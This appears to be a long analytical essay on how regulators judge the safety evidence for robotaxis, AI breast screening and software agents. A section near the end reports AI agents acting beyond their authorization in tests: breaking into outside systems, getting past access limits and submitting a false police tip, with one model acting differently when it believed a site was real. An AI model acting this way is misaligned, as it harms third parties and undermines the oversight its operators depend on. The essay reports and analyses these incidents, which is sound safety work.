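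Zipper reports that Missy Cummings had suspected a flawed update. When he asked Waymo about it, its safety research director replied that every major update goes through "rigorous testing and readiness review." Cummings was right, and the faulty update had presumably passed that review.

Koopman's reset would not have caught this fault through crash data. From October to December 2025, Waymo had about 0.64 injury crashes per million miles, a lower rate than in its earlier driving. An analyst who started a new count in September would have seen a slight improvement while the cars were driving past school buses. Waymo found the problem because it was also tracking how often its cars passed the buses. NHTSA opened its investigation after a media report of a single incident.

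It is unclear whether the fix worked. A complaint in Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* describes an incident with a student still in the road and calls the updates "clearly not working as intended." In November 2026, NHTSA began looking into whether the fix had failed. Most of the violations it is examining happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The fix may have corrected the fault Waymo described but left others. Either way, follow-up data is needed to check a company's statement that it has fixed a problem.

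### Freeways

New roads can expose faults that were already in the software. Waymo's crash comparison leaves out freeways, and Liu pointed out to Zipper that most of the driving had been on urban streets with limits of 35 mph or less. The human benchmark also leaves out freeways, so the comparison is fair, but it can't show how the cars will do at 65 mph, when a mistake is likely to be far more harmful.

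Waymo began offering freeway trips to passengers in California in November 2025. The following April, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. On May 18, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving after each set of incidents and then issued a recall, which it described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The cars had either failed to recognize the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding another hazard.

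That recall covered software going back to March 2022, so the fault does not seem to have come from a recent update. It became apparent once the cars were driving regularly on freeways. A recall that May also concerned faster roads, where a Waymo might slow for a flooded lane without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

By June 29, all of Waymo's driverless cars had new software meant to better recognize construction zones and slow down near them. Waymo told NHTSA that it began returning to freeways on June 25. *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban* (Sataua, 2026) dates the return of rides to late July, possibly because Waymo drove without passengers first.

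The incidents resumed in the fall. Waymo recorded eight cases of its cars in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, then three more on November 9, as Rivers reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). On November 5, three cars entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another Waymo briefly used the shoulder to try to pass Highway Patrol cars that were slowing traffic.

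California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety." The order did not apply in other states, although the cars there had the same problem. By November 18 Waymo had paused driverless freeway rides everywhere, but it kept testing with specialists behind the wheel.

On November 19 Waymo filed two recalls. The first concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo still had no permanent remedy at the end of the month. The second concerned intersections where police or emergency workers direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision. According to Claims Journal, a Waymo had obeyed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had already finished updating the cars for that problem on November 6.

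Reports disagree about how many cars these recalls covered. Rivers gives 4,488, apparently the whole driverless fleet, while The Machine Record, an online register of incidents, cites a report that gives 3,871. The smaller number matches the count in the earlier construction-zone recall, so someone probably copied it from there. The larger number also fits the fleet's growth, since Waymo's recalls covered 3,067 vehicles in December 2025, 3,791 in May 2026 and 3,871 in the July 2 filing. Both November recalls appear to cover the same cars, so adding their totals would count each car twice.

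### Stopping before anyone is hurt

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. California therefore stopped the freeway service without any recorded harm of the kind a trial would use as an endpoint. Monitoring committees accept weaker evidence for harm than for benefit, but they normally have some recorded harm to weigh.

A closer medical parallel is the clinical hold, which lets the FDA halt a drug study that would expose volunteers to an unreasonable and significant risk, even if nobody has become ill. Regulators use this power when they understand how an injury would happen. It is similarly clear how a car driving at speed through a lane where people are working on foot would injure someone.

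The lack of injuries is also weak evidence that the incursions were safe. After 11 incursions without a collision, the 95% upper limit on the chance of a collision in the next one is 24%. That limit would be higher if cars that entered the same closure together counted as one trial. Lowering it would require more collision-free incursions, and nobody would let a fleet keep entering work zones to collect them.

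The best reason for the suspension, though, was that incursions were still happening several times a month after Waymo had tried to fix the problem with its June update. Without the number of freeway miles, we can't tell whether the update made them rarer. The suspension was also limited, since it didn't affect the surface-street service and will end when Waymo can show that its cars detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

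The freeway suspension seems justified as a hold on one use of the cars. Nobody has shown that Waymo's freeway driving is safer overall than human driving, and a pause of weeks or months does little harm while that remains unknown. If Waymo is safer on freeways, a few passengers who ride with human drivers instead will be hurt as a result. Human drivers also stray into closed lanes, and the decision would have been easier to defend with a comparison of how often each does so. The suspension gives no reason to doubt the 82% reduction in injury crashes on surface streets.

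Results also may not carry over to new cities. New York, Massachusetts and Minnesota, where the Doximity signatories want restrictions eased, all have snowy winters. Waymo acknowledges that the cities it operates in get no appreciable snowfall, so neither its crash record nor its benchmark includes driving in snow. Early miles in a new city are too few to estimate the crash rate precisely, as the wide range of possible rates in Austin showed, but a regulator could at least ask for testing in the local weather before allowing passengers.

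### Cruise and the other operators

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed beneath a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi then pulled over to the curb, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet. Most human drivers would probably have stayed where they were. Pulling over is sensible after most collisions, and getting out of a bus's way is usually sensible too. In both cases, the software followed a reasonable rule in a situation where following it was dangerous.

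California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. The department said Cruise had first shown it video that ended before the dragging, which Cruise disputed. State regulators later fined the company after concluding that it had been less than truthful, Zipper reports, and the pedestrian received a settlement of roughly $10 million. General Motors closed Cruise in December 2024.

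This would have been one serious-injury crash in a table of crash rates. It mattered more because regulators depend on companies for much of the evidence, including mileage and written accounts of crashes. A company that leaves out the worst part of one crash gives people a reason to doubt its other reports.

Neither Cruise's failure nor Waymo's success is evidence about the safety of another company's cars, because robotaxi companies write their own software and choose their own sensors, remote staff and release procedures. Tesla relies mainly on cameras, for example, while Waymo also uses radar and lasers. In medicine, a generic drug can rely on the original drug's trials because it has the same active ingredient, but a different drug for the same illness needs its own trials. Three rotavirus vaccines all prevented the disease, but the first caused bowel blockages at least twice as often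 as the other two.

Tesla and Zoox file federal crash reports but need not disclose their mileage, and in January 2026 a spokesman for IIHS told Zipper that there was not enough data on either company's robotaxis "to draw any conclusions." Both ran much smaller services than Waymo, in far fewer cities. A policy of expanding all autonomous vehicles because of Waymo's good record would therefore include companies that have not shown a similar record.

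### A driving test for each release

Road miles accumulate slowly and become weaker evidence as the software changes. A test that examiners can repeat on every version would avoid part of this problem. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, propose one that an outside body could run without seeing how the software works. Henry Liu, who leads this work at the University of Michigan, had told Zipper that he wanted "designed experiments," so he is partly arguing for his own solution. But his complaint that companies reveal little about their internal testing is fair.

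The first part resembles a driver's license exam. It tests separate skills, such as turning left across traffic or responding to a pedestrian, at several levels of difficulty. When another car cuts in, for instance, the difficulty depends on how hard the tested car must brake to avoid a collision. The researchers took the human standard from 11,701 real cut-ins. A high-risk case requires harder braking than drivers used in about 99% of them. The examiners leave out cases that no human driver could have handled. They run each case three times, and any collision is a failure.

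The second part estimates the software's overall crash rate in simulated traffic. Crashes are so rare that ordinary simulated driving would take too long, so the other simulated vehicles behave dangerously more often than real ones do. Importance sampling corrects for this. If the simulation stages a dangerous maneuver 1,000 times as often as it happens in real traffic, a resulting crash counts as one-thousandth of a crash. The estimate will be right on average if the simulated traffic is realistic. With human drivers only, the simulation produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records.

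*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of the method on Autoware.Universe, free driving software that is popular in research. The software passed on only 6 of 14 skills. It collided in 79% of tests with a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, and in 71% of those where an oncoming vehicle strayed into its lane. In simulated traffic it crashed about once every 330 miles, or 1,000 times as often as a human driver. The test also revealed that the software stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, a fault that its developers then fixed.

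The team also ran small trials on a real track. A Tesla Model 3 with the company's driver-assistance software passed on the two skills they tested. This is too little evidence to judge even that version of the software.

These results show that the test can identify very bad software, but not yet that it can detect when a good system has become slightly worse, which a regulator would need to know about a new Waymo release. The conditions were also easy, with a 30 mph limit, daylight and no rain or snow, so passing wouldn't show whether the software can handle closed freeway lanes. The 14 skills relate to crash types that make up about 63% of crashes reported in the local county.

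Examiners can base a new test case on each recall. They could test every later release with a stopped school bus, cones across a freeway lane, or an officer who disappears behind a truck. The scores could also help set how much to discount miles driven on older software. If a release did as well as its predecessor on the same cases, most of the credit for earlier driving could carry over. If it did worse, the company would have to earn that credit again. Examiners would need to keep some cases secret so that companies couldn't tune their software to pass them.

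## Applying the test to clinical AI and software agents

Waymo is hard to judge mainly because we have to estimate what human drivers would have done on the same miles. A hospital testing an AI system can avoid this problem by randomly assigning patients to care with or without the system. The comparison is harder for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, than for cars, because nobody has a human error rate to compare with theirs.

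### Sweden's trial of AI-supported breast screening

Sweden regularly invites women aged 40 to 74 for mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast. Two radiologists normally read each one, and radiologists are in short supply. A trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could replace many of the second readings without increasing the number of missed cancers.

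Between April 2021 and December 2022, the investigators randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, a commercial system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read each mammogram that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to check.

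The primary endpoint was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear mammogram and before the next screening is due. They tend to be aggressive and include cancers that radiologists missed. But they take about two years to appear, so the investigators also planned an earlier safety analysis based on how many cancers the radiologists found at screening.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the results of that analysis for the first 80,033 women. With AI, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 without it. They called back 2.2% of women for more tests with AI and 2.0% without it, and 1.5% of women in each group had a false alarm. The ASCO Post reports that AI also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

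These results gave no reason to stop the trial. The analysis was meant to catch a fall in detection, and detection had not fallen. The evidence of benefit was also too weak, because the p-value of 0.052 just missed the ordinary 5% threshold and was about 50 times the Haybittle-Peto threshold. The women in the control group were receiving the established standard of care, so there was little of the pressure that the AZT board had faced. Enrollment continued until about 26,000 more women had joined.

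*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that the full trial detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without, a 29% increase. The apparent benefit had grown since the interim analysis. When researchers stop a trial early because the results look good, those results tend to overstate the benefit, but this trial continued past its interim analysis.

### What the interval cancers showed

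Radiologists can't tell at the time which cancers they have missed, so the interim analysis could not rule out that the software was finding more slow-growing cancers while the loss of a second reader let more dangerous ones through. Finding more cancers can even harm women, since some are diagnosed with and treated for cancers that would never have made them ill. Doctors call this overdiagnosis, and it makes the detection rate a risky surrogate for the benefit of screening.

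*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson et al., 2026) reported MASAI's final results in The Lancet in January 2026. There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to test whether a new method is at worst slightly worse than the old one, and the investigators had set that margin at 20%. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The AI passed because the upper limit was below 1.20.

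It passed narrowly. By the usual approximation, two or three more interval cancers in the AI group would have pushed the upper limit past 1.20. The trial showed that a screening service can drop most second readings without adding more than about 3 interval cancers per 10,000 women. It did not show that AI "cuts interval cancers by 12%," as AusDoc reported in its headline. If AI made no difference, a gap of 11 or more cancers would still occur about 41% of the time.

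The interval cancers in the AI group also looked less dangerous. Gommers and colleagues counted 43 cancers of the more aggressive subtypes, compared with 59 in the control group, and 38 large tumors, compared with 48. They rightly present these counts as descriptive, because even the larger gap could easily be due to chance.

Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, a statistically significant increase. This is weaker support than it seems, because extra detections raise sensitivity even if all the extra cancers are harmless. The published rates imply that radiologists found about 340 cancers with AI and 265 without it, so the AI group had about 75 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer found between screenings (interval cancers). If the number of interval cancers hadn't changed, the extra detections alone would have raised sensitivity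 to about 79%.

Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found later, at the next screening or after it. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel thinks the gain is genuine because most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes, which is fairly reassuring. Sensitivity also rose for invasive cancers but not for those still confined to where they began, which are more likely to be overdiagnosed. The next round of screening would be a firmer test, because the AI group should have fewer cancers left to find if the software caught them early. Showing an effect on deaths would take many more women and years.

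### Health services that didn't wait

By the time the final results appeared, many Swedish regions were already introducing AI into their screening, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, said there was "a rather low bar to get started," since a region mostly has to connect the software to its existing computer systems. A year earlier, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* had described radiologists using AI in Germany's national screening program.

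These services expanded based on evidence about detection and workload, before anyone knew whether more cancers were being missed. Doctors had done much the same with encainide and flecainide, but this time it turned out acceptably. The early adopters had some good reasons to go ahead, since they were short of radiologists, a trial with the right endpoint was already under way, and a region can switch the software off. But they were also somewhat lucky, because the interim results had not ruled out a rise in interval cancers.

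ecancer reports that the MASAI investigators think the final results could justify bringing AI into screening programs, particularly where staff are scarce. That seems fair for the system and reading rule the trial tested. A region that buys different software, or sends fewer mammograms to a second reader, has changed the treatment and would need to track its own interval cancers to know whether the result still holds.

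The ScreenTrustMRI trial, described in *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, also reported an early outcome before the one that matters most. An AI tool scored mammograms that radiologists had judged clear. Women whose scores were in the top 6.9% could join, and the investigators randomly assigned them to have an MRI or not. The primary endpoint is advanced breast cancer over 27 months, but the protocol called for first reporting the cancers that MRI found.

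The control group had no scans, so the early outcome could hardly have favored it. A high count would show that the AI was picking women who had hidden cancers. The 27-month comparison is meant to test whether finding those cancers sooner prevents advanced disease, which the count couldn't show.

### How often do software agents go wrong?

MASAI used randomization to form its comparison groups, and its investigators could count women and cancers with little dispute. It is not easy to count the equivalent cases or outcomes for software agents, which browse websites, fill in forms and run programs for their users.

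Several incidents in 2026 involved Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection live. In separate tests, the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that one model, Claude Mythos 5, went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs. All these models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking.

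Digital Trends reports another count from the institute's testing, 19 unauthorized actions in 122 runs, which covers both Anthropic and OpenAI models. The table shows how much the apparent rate depends on the denominator.

| What was counted | Events | Exposure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in which Mythos 5 exceeded its scope | 9 | 43 runs | 1 in 5 |
| Unauthorized actions by two companies' models | 19 | 122 runs | 1 for every 6 runs |
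| Break-ins found by Anthropic's first review | 3 | about 141,000 runs | 1 in 47,000 |
| Break-ins found by its wider search | 4 | about 481 million transcripts | 1 in 120 million |

These rates would differ anyway because the events differ in severity, but most of the enormous spread comes from the exposure used as the denominator. Anthropic made its last search as wide as it could, so it included huge numbers of transcripts in which Claude had little or no opportunity to break into anything. Counting them lowers the rate, just as counting parked hours would lower a robotaxi's crash rate. BTW Media makes a similar objection to the 141,000, calling it the scope of a review rather than the basis for a failure rate, because the runs differed in model, set-up and opportunity.

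A better unit might be a run in which the agent could reach an outside system and had some reason to. Someone would have to identify those runs, though, and even Anthropic had trouble identifying its own. Its first review missed a set of transcripts from runs that turned out to have internet access, including the fourth break-in. CAST's committee had a similar problem with deaths that the clinics had not yet reported, but its staff knew which patients to ask about.

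A human benchmark would require knowing how often people make the same mistakes. Hackers hired to test a company's defenses must sometimes stray outside the agreed targets, and members of the public certainly send false tips to the police. But nobody records these lapses per task the way police record crashes. A per-task benchmark could also mislead, since an agent may attempt thousands of tasks while a person does one. The agent could make fewer mistakes per task than a person and still cause far more harm in a day.

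The models also change quickly. Security Affairs' *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* reports that Anthropic recreated the incidents and ran newer models through them. Severely harmful actions fell from 82% of runs to between 31% and 33%. A regulator relying on the older record would have overstated the danger in those scenarios, though a third is still alarming. The true improvement may be smaller, because Anthropic chose the scenarios that earlier models had failed, and the newer models may have weaknesses in other scenarios.

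Finally, many runs of one model are not many independent trials. The same outside partner had built the tests in all four break-ins, so they came from something close to a common-cause failure. Medical statisticians meet this problem when they assign whole clinics to a treatment, because patients at one clinic tend to resemble each other. They shrink the sample to an effective size:

**effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)**

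Here n is the total number of runs, m is the number in each test set-up, and ρ measures how alike the runs in one set-up are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If a company has 100,000 failure-free runs, with 1,000 from each of 100 set-ups, and ρ is 0.1, the effective sample is only about 990. By the rule of three, the company could then rule out a failure rate above roughly 1 in 330. If all the runs were unrelated, it could rule out a rate above roughly 1 in 33,000. The value of 0.1 is invented, but even a small correlation greatly reduces the effective sample when a company repeats the same test a thousand times.

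### Anthropic's suspension of live web access

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, covers less serious behavior. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on what it could fetch. Some of the sites belonged to U.S. federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

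In the best-known case, on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly chosen webpages and carry them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and Claude filled in the form to suggest it might have information about a killing. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to police. Police learned of it only when Anthropic told them 81 days later, on October 7, a date given in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*.

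*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. It was reasonable to do this without knowing the rate of harm, because Anthropic had transcripts that showed exactly what Claude did. It also had an explanation for most of the cases, which it calls "persistence": when Claude can't finish a task as instructed, it works around the obstacle instead of stopping. Pausing internal testing also takes nothing away from patients or passengers.

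The pause was unusual by medical standards, however. It applied to Anthropic's evaluations, while customers could still use Claude agents on the live web. This is like stopping a drug trial but leaving the drug in pharmacies. There is a case for pausing only the evaluations, since they run in great numbers with nobody waiting for the answer, and some of them push a model to get past obstacles. But an agent working for an ordinary customer could also fill in a form it should have left alone.

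Suspending live access also limits what can be learned, because tests on imitation websites may not reveal how Claude behaves on real ones. Security Affairs describes a research model that took its surroundings for a simulation until it recognized a real company's name, and then treated that company as off limits. If a model's behavior depends on whether it thinks a site is real, offline tests could make the model look better or worse than it is.

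Deciding when to resume is harder. Notimerica's *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) gives the condition for resuming as being able to guarantee control of the agents, a worthy aim but hard for an outsider to check. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic had been more specific about earlier pauses. It restarted its internal hacking tests once it had built a monitor that blocks escape attempts and alerts a person, reviewed recent transcripts, and moved high-risk tests into stronger isolation. It also stopped some higher-risk training for several weeks and kept part of it on hold until staff could review the training tasks by hand.

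Those conditions describe safeguards, but a regulator would also want a test result. One option is to replay each known incident until the new version has gone 300 runs without a severe action, which would put its rate of severe actions in that scenario below about 1%. A model that still takes a severe action in 31% of runs would have only about a 2% chance of getting through the first ten without one. Outsiders could check a claim that a model had passed, but passing wouldn't show that the model is safe in situations nobody has thought of.

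### Staged releases and what they can detect

Software companies often release a new version to a small share of users first and expand if nothing goes wrong. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have similarly released models to selected partners first. When Anthropic introduced a version of Claude that operates a web browser, it began with 1,000 subscribers to a plan costing $100 to $200 a month, according to *Anthropic’s auto-clicking AI Chrome extension raises browser-hijacking concerns*.

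A small first group limits how many people a fault can hurt, but it doesn't by itself provide a good comparison. People who pay that much and join a waiting list probably differ from later users in how they work and what they notice. A company gets better evidence from a randomized trial, in which it randomly gives some users the new version and leaves the rest on the old one. The old version then serves as the benchmark, a role human workers can't fill.

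Since the results arrive continuously, the company needs an anytime-valid test. The formula for detecting a rise in crashes works here too, with E as the number of errors the old version would have made on the same tasks. If the new version doubles the error rate, a test with r set at 2 will typically cross the threshold of 20 when E reaches about 7.8. The table applies this to 1,000 users who each give the agent 20 tasks a day.

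| Old version's error rate | Tasks needed to detect a doubling | Time with 1,000 users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 tasks | 7,800 | 9 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 tasks | 780,000 | 39 days |
| 1 in 10 million tasks | 78 million | 11 years |

A staged release is very good at catching frequent errors that show up at once, such as crashes, failed tasks or actions that users immediately undo, and it can let developers stop a bad update the same day. For rare errors, it does little more than limit how many people are harmed at first. An early stage with no such errors is almost no evidence that the update is safe to release more widely.

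Delayed harm is a problem even when it is common. If the company moves everyone to the new version after a week, it has no comparison group left when the harm appears. It can instead keep a random group on the old version for several months, roughly as MASAI did when it followed both groups for two years. This works only if someone eventually reports the harm and traces it to the agent. The Philadelphia police were not Claude users and didn't know anything had happened, and in an ordinary activity log the false tip might have looked like a successfully completed form.

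Comparing versions also can't reveal a fault that both share. If the old and new agents are equally likely to bypass a paywall, the comparison will show no difference. Other dangers depend on the size of the release. Criminals can hide instructions in a webpage to hijack any agent that reads it, but they gain little from attacking 1,000 people compared with attacking millions. Small stages may therefore go smoothly because criminals have not yet started targeting the agent.

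## Deciding how fast to expand

Slotkin's seventh premise is that more people would die from waiting for better evidence than rapid expansion would put at risk. A staged release limits how many people a bad product can hurt, but it also makes some people wait for the benefits of a good one. A regulator therefore needs an estimate of the harm a delay would cause.

### RAND's model of early and late deployment

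The best-known estimate comes from RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), in which Nidhi Kalra and David Groves modeled American road deaths in 500 possible futures. In one example, driverless cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than the average human driver. They are about 90% safer by 2035 and account for 80% of all miles by 2060. By 2070, they have saved about 1.1 million lives.

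In the other example, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Buyers then adopt them faster, taking 30 years to reach 80% of miles driven, but by 2070 the cars have saved only 580,000 lives. Early release saved more lives in the long term in every scenario the researchers tried, and in the near term in most of them.

Waymo cites this research to explain why it doesn't wait until the technology is perfect. The research supports that decision well, but it is much less useful for deciding how fast to expand a fleet that is already running. The model compares release dates 20 years apart, while a regulator deciding whether Waymo may double its fleet is choosing between now and perhaps six months from now. The model also assumes that the 10% safety advantage is known. By Kalra's own earlier estimates, even a 20% reduction in deaths would take about 5 billion miles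 to demonstrate, so nobody could have known in 2020 that the cars had reached the threshold.

The results also depend on the assumption that cars improve faster when they drive more. In the two examples, early release makes the cars nearly perfect about five years sooner and puts them on sale 20 years sooner, so the head start in sales probably accounts for most of the gap. The model in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) calculates the deaths that follow from the user's assumptions. Kalra and Groves stress that it doesn't predict how quickly the cars will spread or improve.

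Kalra thought that a backlash after one crash could halt the industry and cause more deaths than anything else. She did not conclude that cars should go on sale as soon as they beat the average driver, and thought "the right answer is probably somewhere in between." Teoh and colleagues give two examples of such crashes, the Cruise dragging and a 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Both companies' programs ended. RAND discloses that Kalra's spouse had worked on Google's driverless car project, which became Waymo, and was then president of a robotics company in the same business. It states that neither he nor the companies influenced the research.

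### What six months' delay would cost

At current rates, Waymo has about 3.1 fewer injury crashes and 0.2 fewer serious ones per million miles than the human benchmark. If each robotaxi mile replaces an average human mile, doubling Waymo's 4 million miles a week would prevent about 12 more injury crashes a week. If a regulator delayed that doubling by six months, there would be about 320 more injury crashes, 21 of them serious. Using the more cautious estimate of an 85% reduction in serious crashes, the delay would lead to about 19 more serious crashes instead of 21.

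These are substantial numbers, and a regulator shouldn't treat delay as harmless. But they are far below the 39,000 annual deaths that Slotkin cites. Human drivers would have only two or three fatal crashes over those 104 million miles, so a fleet could prevent at most that many. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) puts total American driving at 3.3 trillion miles a year, and Waymo accounts for about one mile in 16,000.

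The large forecasts of injuries avoided assume much wider use of driverless cars. Scimex's *Self-driving cars could help avoid traffic injuries* describes a forecast in the journal JAMA Surgery that driverless cars could prevent between 67,000 and more than 1 million American injuries over a decade. In the low case, they account for 1% of miles and halve the risk of injury. In the high case, they reach 10% of miles by 2035 and cut the risk by 80%. The tenfold difference in use explains far more of the gap between the two estimates than the difference in safety does. Waymo's fleet would have to be about 160 times as large to reach even 1% of American driving.

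### When robotaxi trips don't replace driving

All these estimates assume that robotaxis take the place of human driving. A robotaxi that carries someone who would have taken the train adds a car to the road, and even a very safe car sometimes crashes. For every million robotaxi miles, the number of injury crashes avoided is:

**3.77s − 0.67**

Here s is the number of human-driven miles that each robotaxi mile replaces. The result falls to zero when s is 0.18, so Waymo's service would increase injury crashes only if more than 82% of its miles were additional driving.

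Waymo would cause a net increase in injury crashes if more than about 80% of its miles replaced no human driving. Waymo makes a similar-sounding claim, that it would have to increase overall driving by more than 80% to cause a net increase in crashes, which is wrong as stated. In a city where people drive 1 billion miles a year, if Waymo added 10 million miles by carrying only former train passengers, total driving would rise by just 1%, but there would be about 7 more injury crashes. If Waymo's cars instead replaced every human driver, total driving could grow more than fivefold before injury crashes rose.

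Waymo's empty miles bring it closer to that threshold than it might seem. *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) analyzed 86 million miles that Waymo reported to California regulators from August 2023 through December 2025. The cars had a passenger for only about 54% of those miles. That share began at 36% and leveled off at 55% to 57% from mid-2025. A rider who leaves their own car at home for a one-mile trip therefore replaces one human-driven mile with nearly two robotaxi miles. The increase is smaller if the rider would otherwise have taken an Uber, because roughly 40% of conventional ride-hailing miles are empty too.

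There is no good public data on what Waymo riders would have done without the service, but UC Davis describes a survey of 7,333 ride-hailing trips in California in 2018 and 2019. About 47% replaced public transit, carpooling, walking or cycling, and another 5.8% would not have happened without ride-hailing. The table shows how the benefit of robotaxis changes depending on what riders would otherwise have done. The row based on the survey assumes the remaining 47% of trips replaced the rider's own car.

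| What the robotaxi trips replace | Human miles replaced per robotaxi mile | Injury crashes avoided per million robotaxi miles | Serious crashes avoided per million robotaxi miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human driving, mile for mile | 1.00 | 3.1 | 0.20 |
| Uber and Lyft trips | 0.89 | 2.7 | 0.18 |
| Trips in the rider's own car | 0.54 | 1.4 | 0.10 |
| The mix in the California survey | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.04 |
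| Only transit, walking, cycling and new trips | 0 | 0.7 more crashes | 0.01 more crashes |

With the survey's mix, about nine-tenths of the reduction in injury crashes disappears. If we also use the Insurance Institute's lower San Francisco benchmark, which reduces Waymo's overall advantage to 71%, the small remaining reduction becomes a small increase. The calculation is rough because it uses trips instead of miles, assumes that no carpool trip saved any driving, and ignores the chance that someone who walked or cycled would have been hit by a car. It is probably too pessimistic about Waymo's current service, since many of its riders would otherwise have taken an Uber.

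The little direct evidence about Waymo's riders is mixed. YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) compares 268 people who started using Waymo in late 2025 with Uber riders in the same areas who never did. Uber use fell by 13.8% among the adopters and 13.2% among the others, so Waymo doesn't seem to have drawn many trips from Uber. The adopters' total ride-hailing trips rose by 11%. But they were unusually heavy users who chose to try Waymo, and some may have been about to travel more anyway. The receipt data also can't show whether the extra rides replaced trips in their own cars.

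Waymo points to studies in which shared autonomous vehicles greatly reduce total driving, but similar predictions about ride-hailing were wrong. Mission Local's *Autonomous vehicles threaten to worsen congestion, experts say* (2023) reports that an MIT team predicted in 2014 that Uber and Lyft might make 40% of New York's taxis unnecessary. Instead, many people replaced bus and subway trips with cheap rides, and traffic grew. Waymo's California trips averaged 1.4 passengers, and Abdelhalim sees little sign that people are sharing rides.

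The effect on safety therefore depends on prices and what other transport is available, as well as on how well the cars drive. A regulator could require operators to ask a random sample of riders how they would otherwise have made the trip, and to repeat the survey as robotaxis get cheaper, because the answers may change.

### Why expanding a fleet differs from stopping a trial

When a committee stops a trial for benefit, it usually offers everyone the treatment and loses the control group. This is hard to undo, which is a large part of why stopping boundaries are so strict. A city that lets a robotaxi fleet double can still compare it with human drivers, collects evidence twice as fast, and can reverse the decision, so it makes sense to require less evidence for one modest increase than for ending a trial.

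The miles that supply the evidence also expose people to any faults in the cars. Whether a bigger fleet increases the harm depends on the type of fault. If an update triples the injury-crash rate, an alarm based on the fleet's own past rate goes off after about 4 million miles. By then the update has caused only about five extra injury crashes, whatever the fleet's size.

This works only if the data reach the alarm promptly. Public federal crash reports lag by several months, according to Scanlon and colleagues. With a three-month lag, a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would have about 70 extra injury crashes before an outsider could see the first of them. A fleet ten times as large would have about 700. A fleet that grows faster therefore needs faster reporting to limit the harm. Even immediate reporting doesn't help much with common-cause failures, because all the cars may fail on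 the same day.

### Conditional approval of drugs

The FDA's accelerated approval program is a closer parallel to fleet expansion than stopping a trial is. Since 1992, the FDA has been able to use it to approve a drug for a serious condition if the drug improves a surrogate measure that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run further trials to confirm the benefit, and the FDA can withdraw approval if they fail. The AIDS epidemic was a major reason for creating the program.

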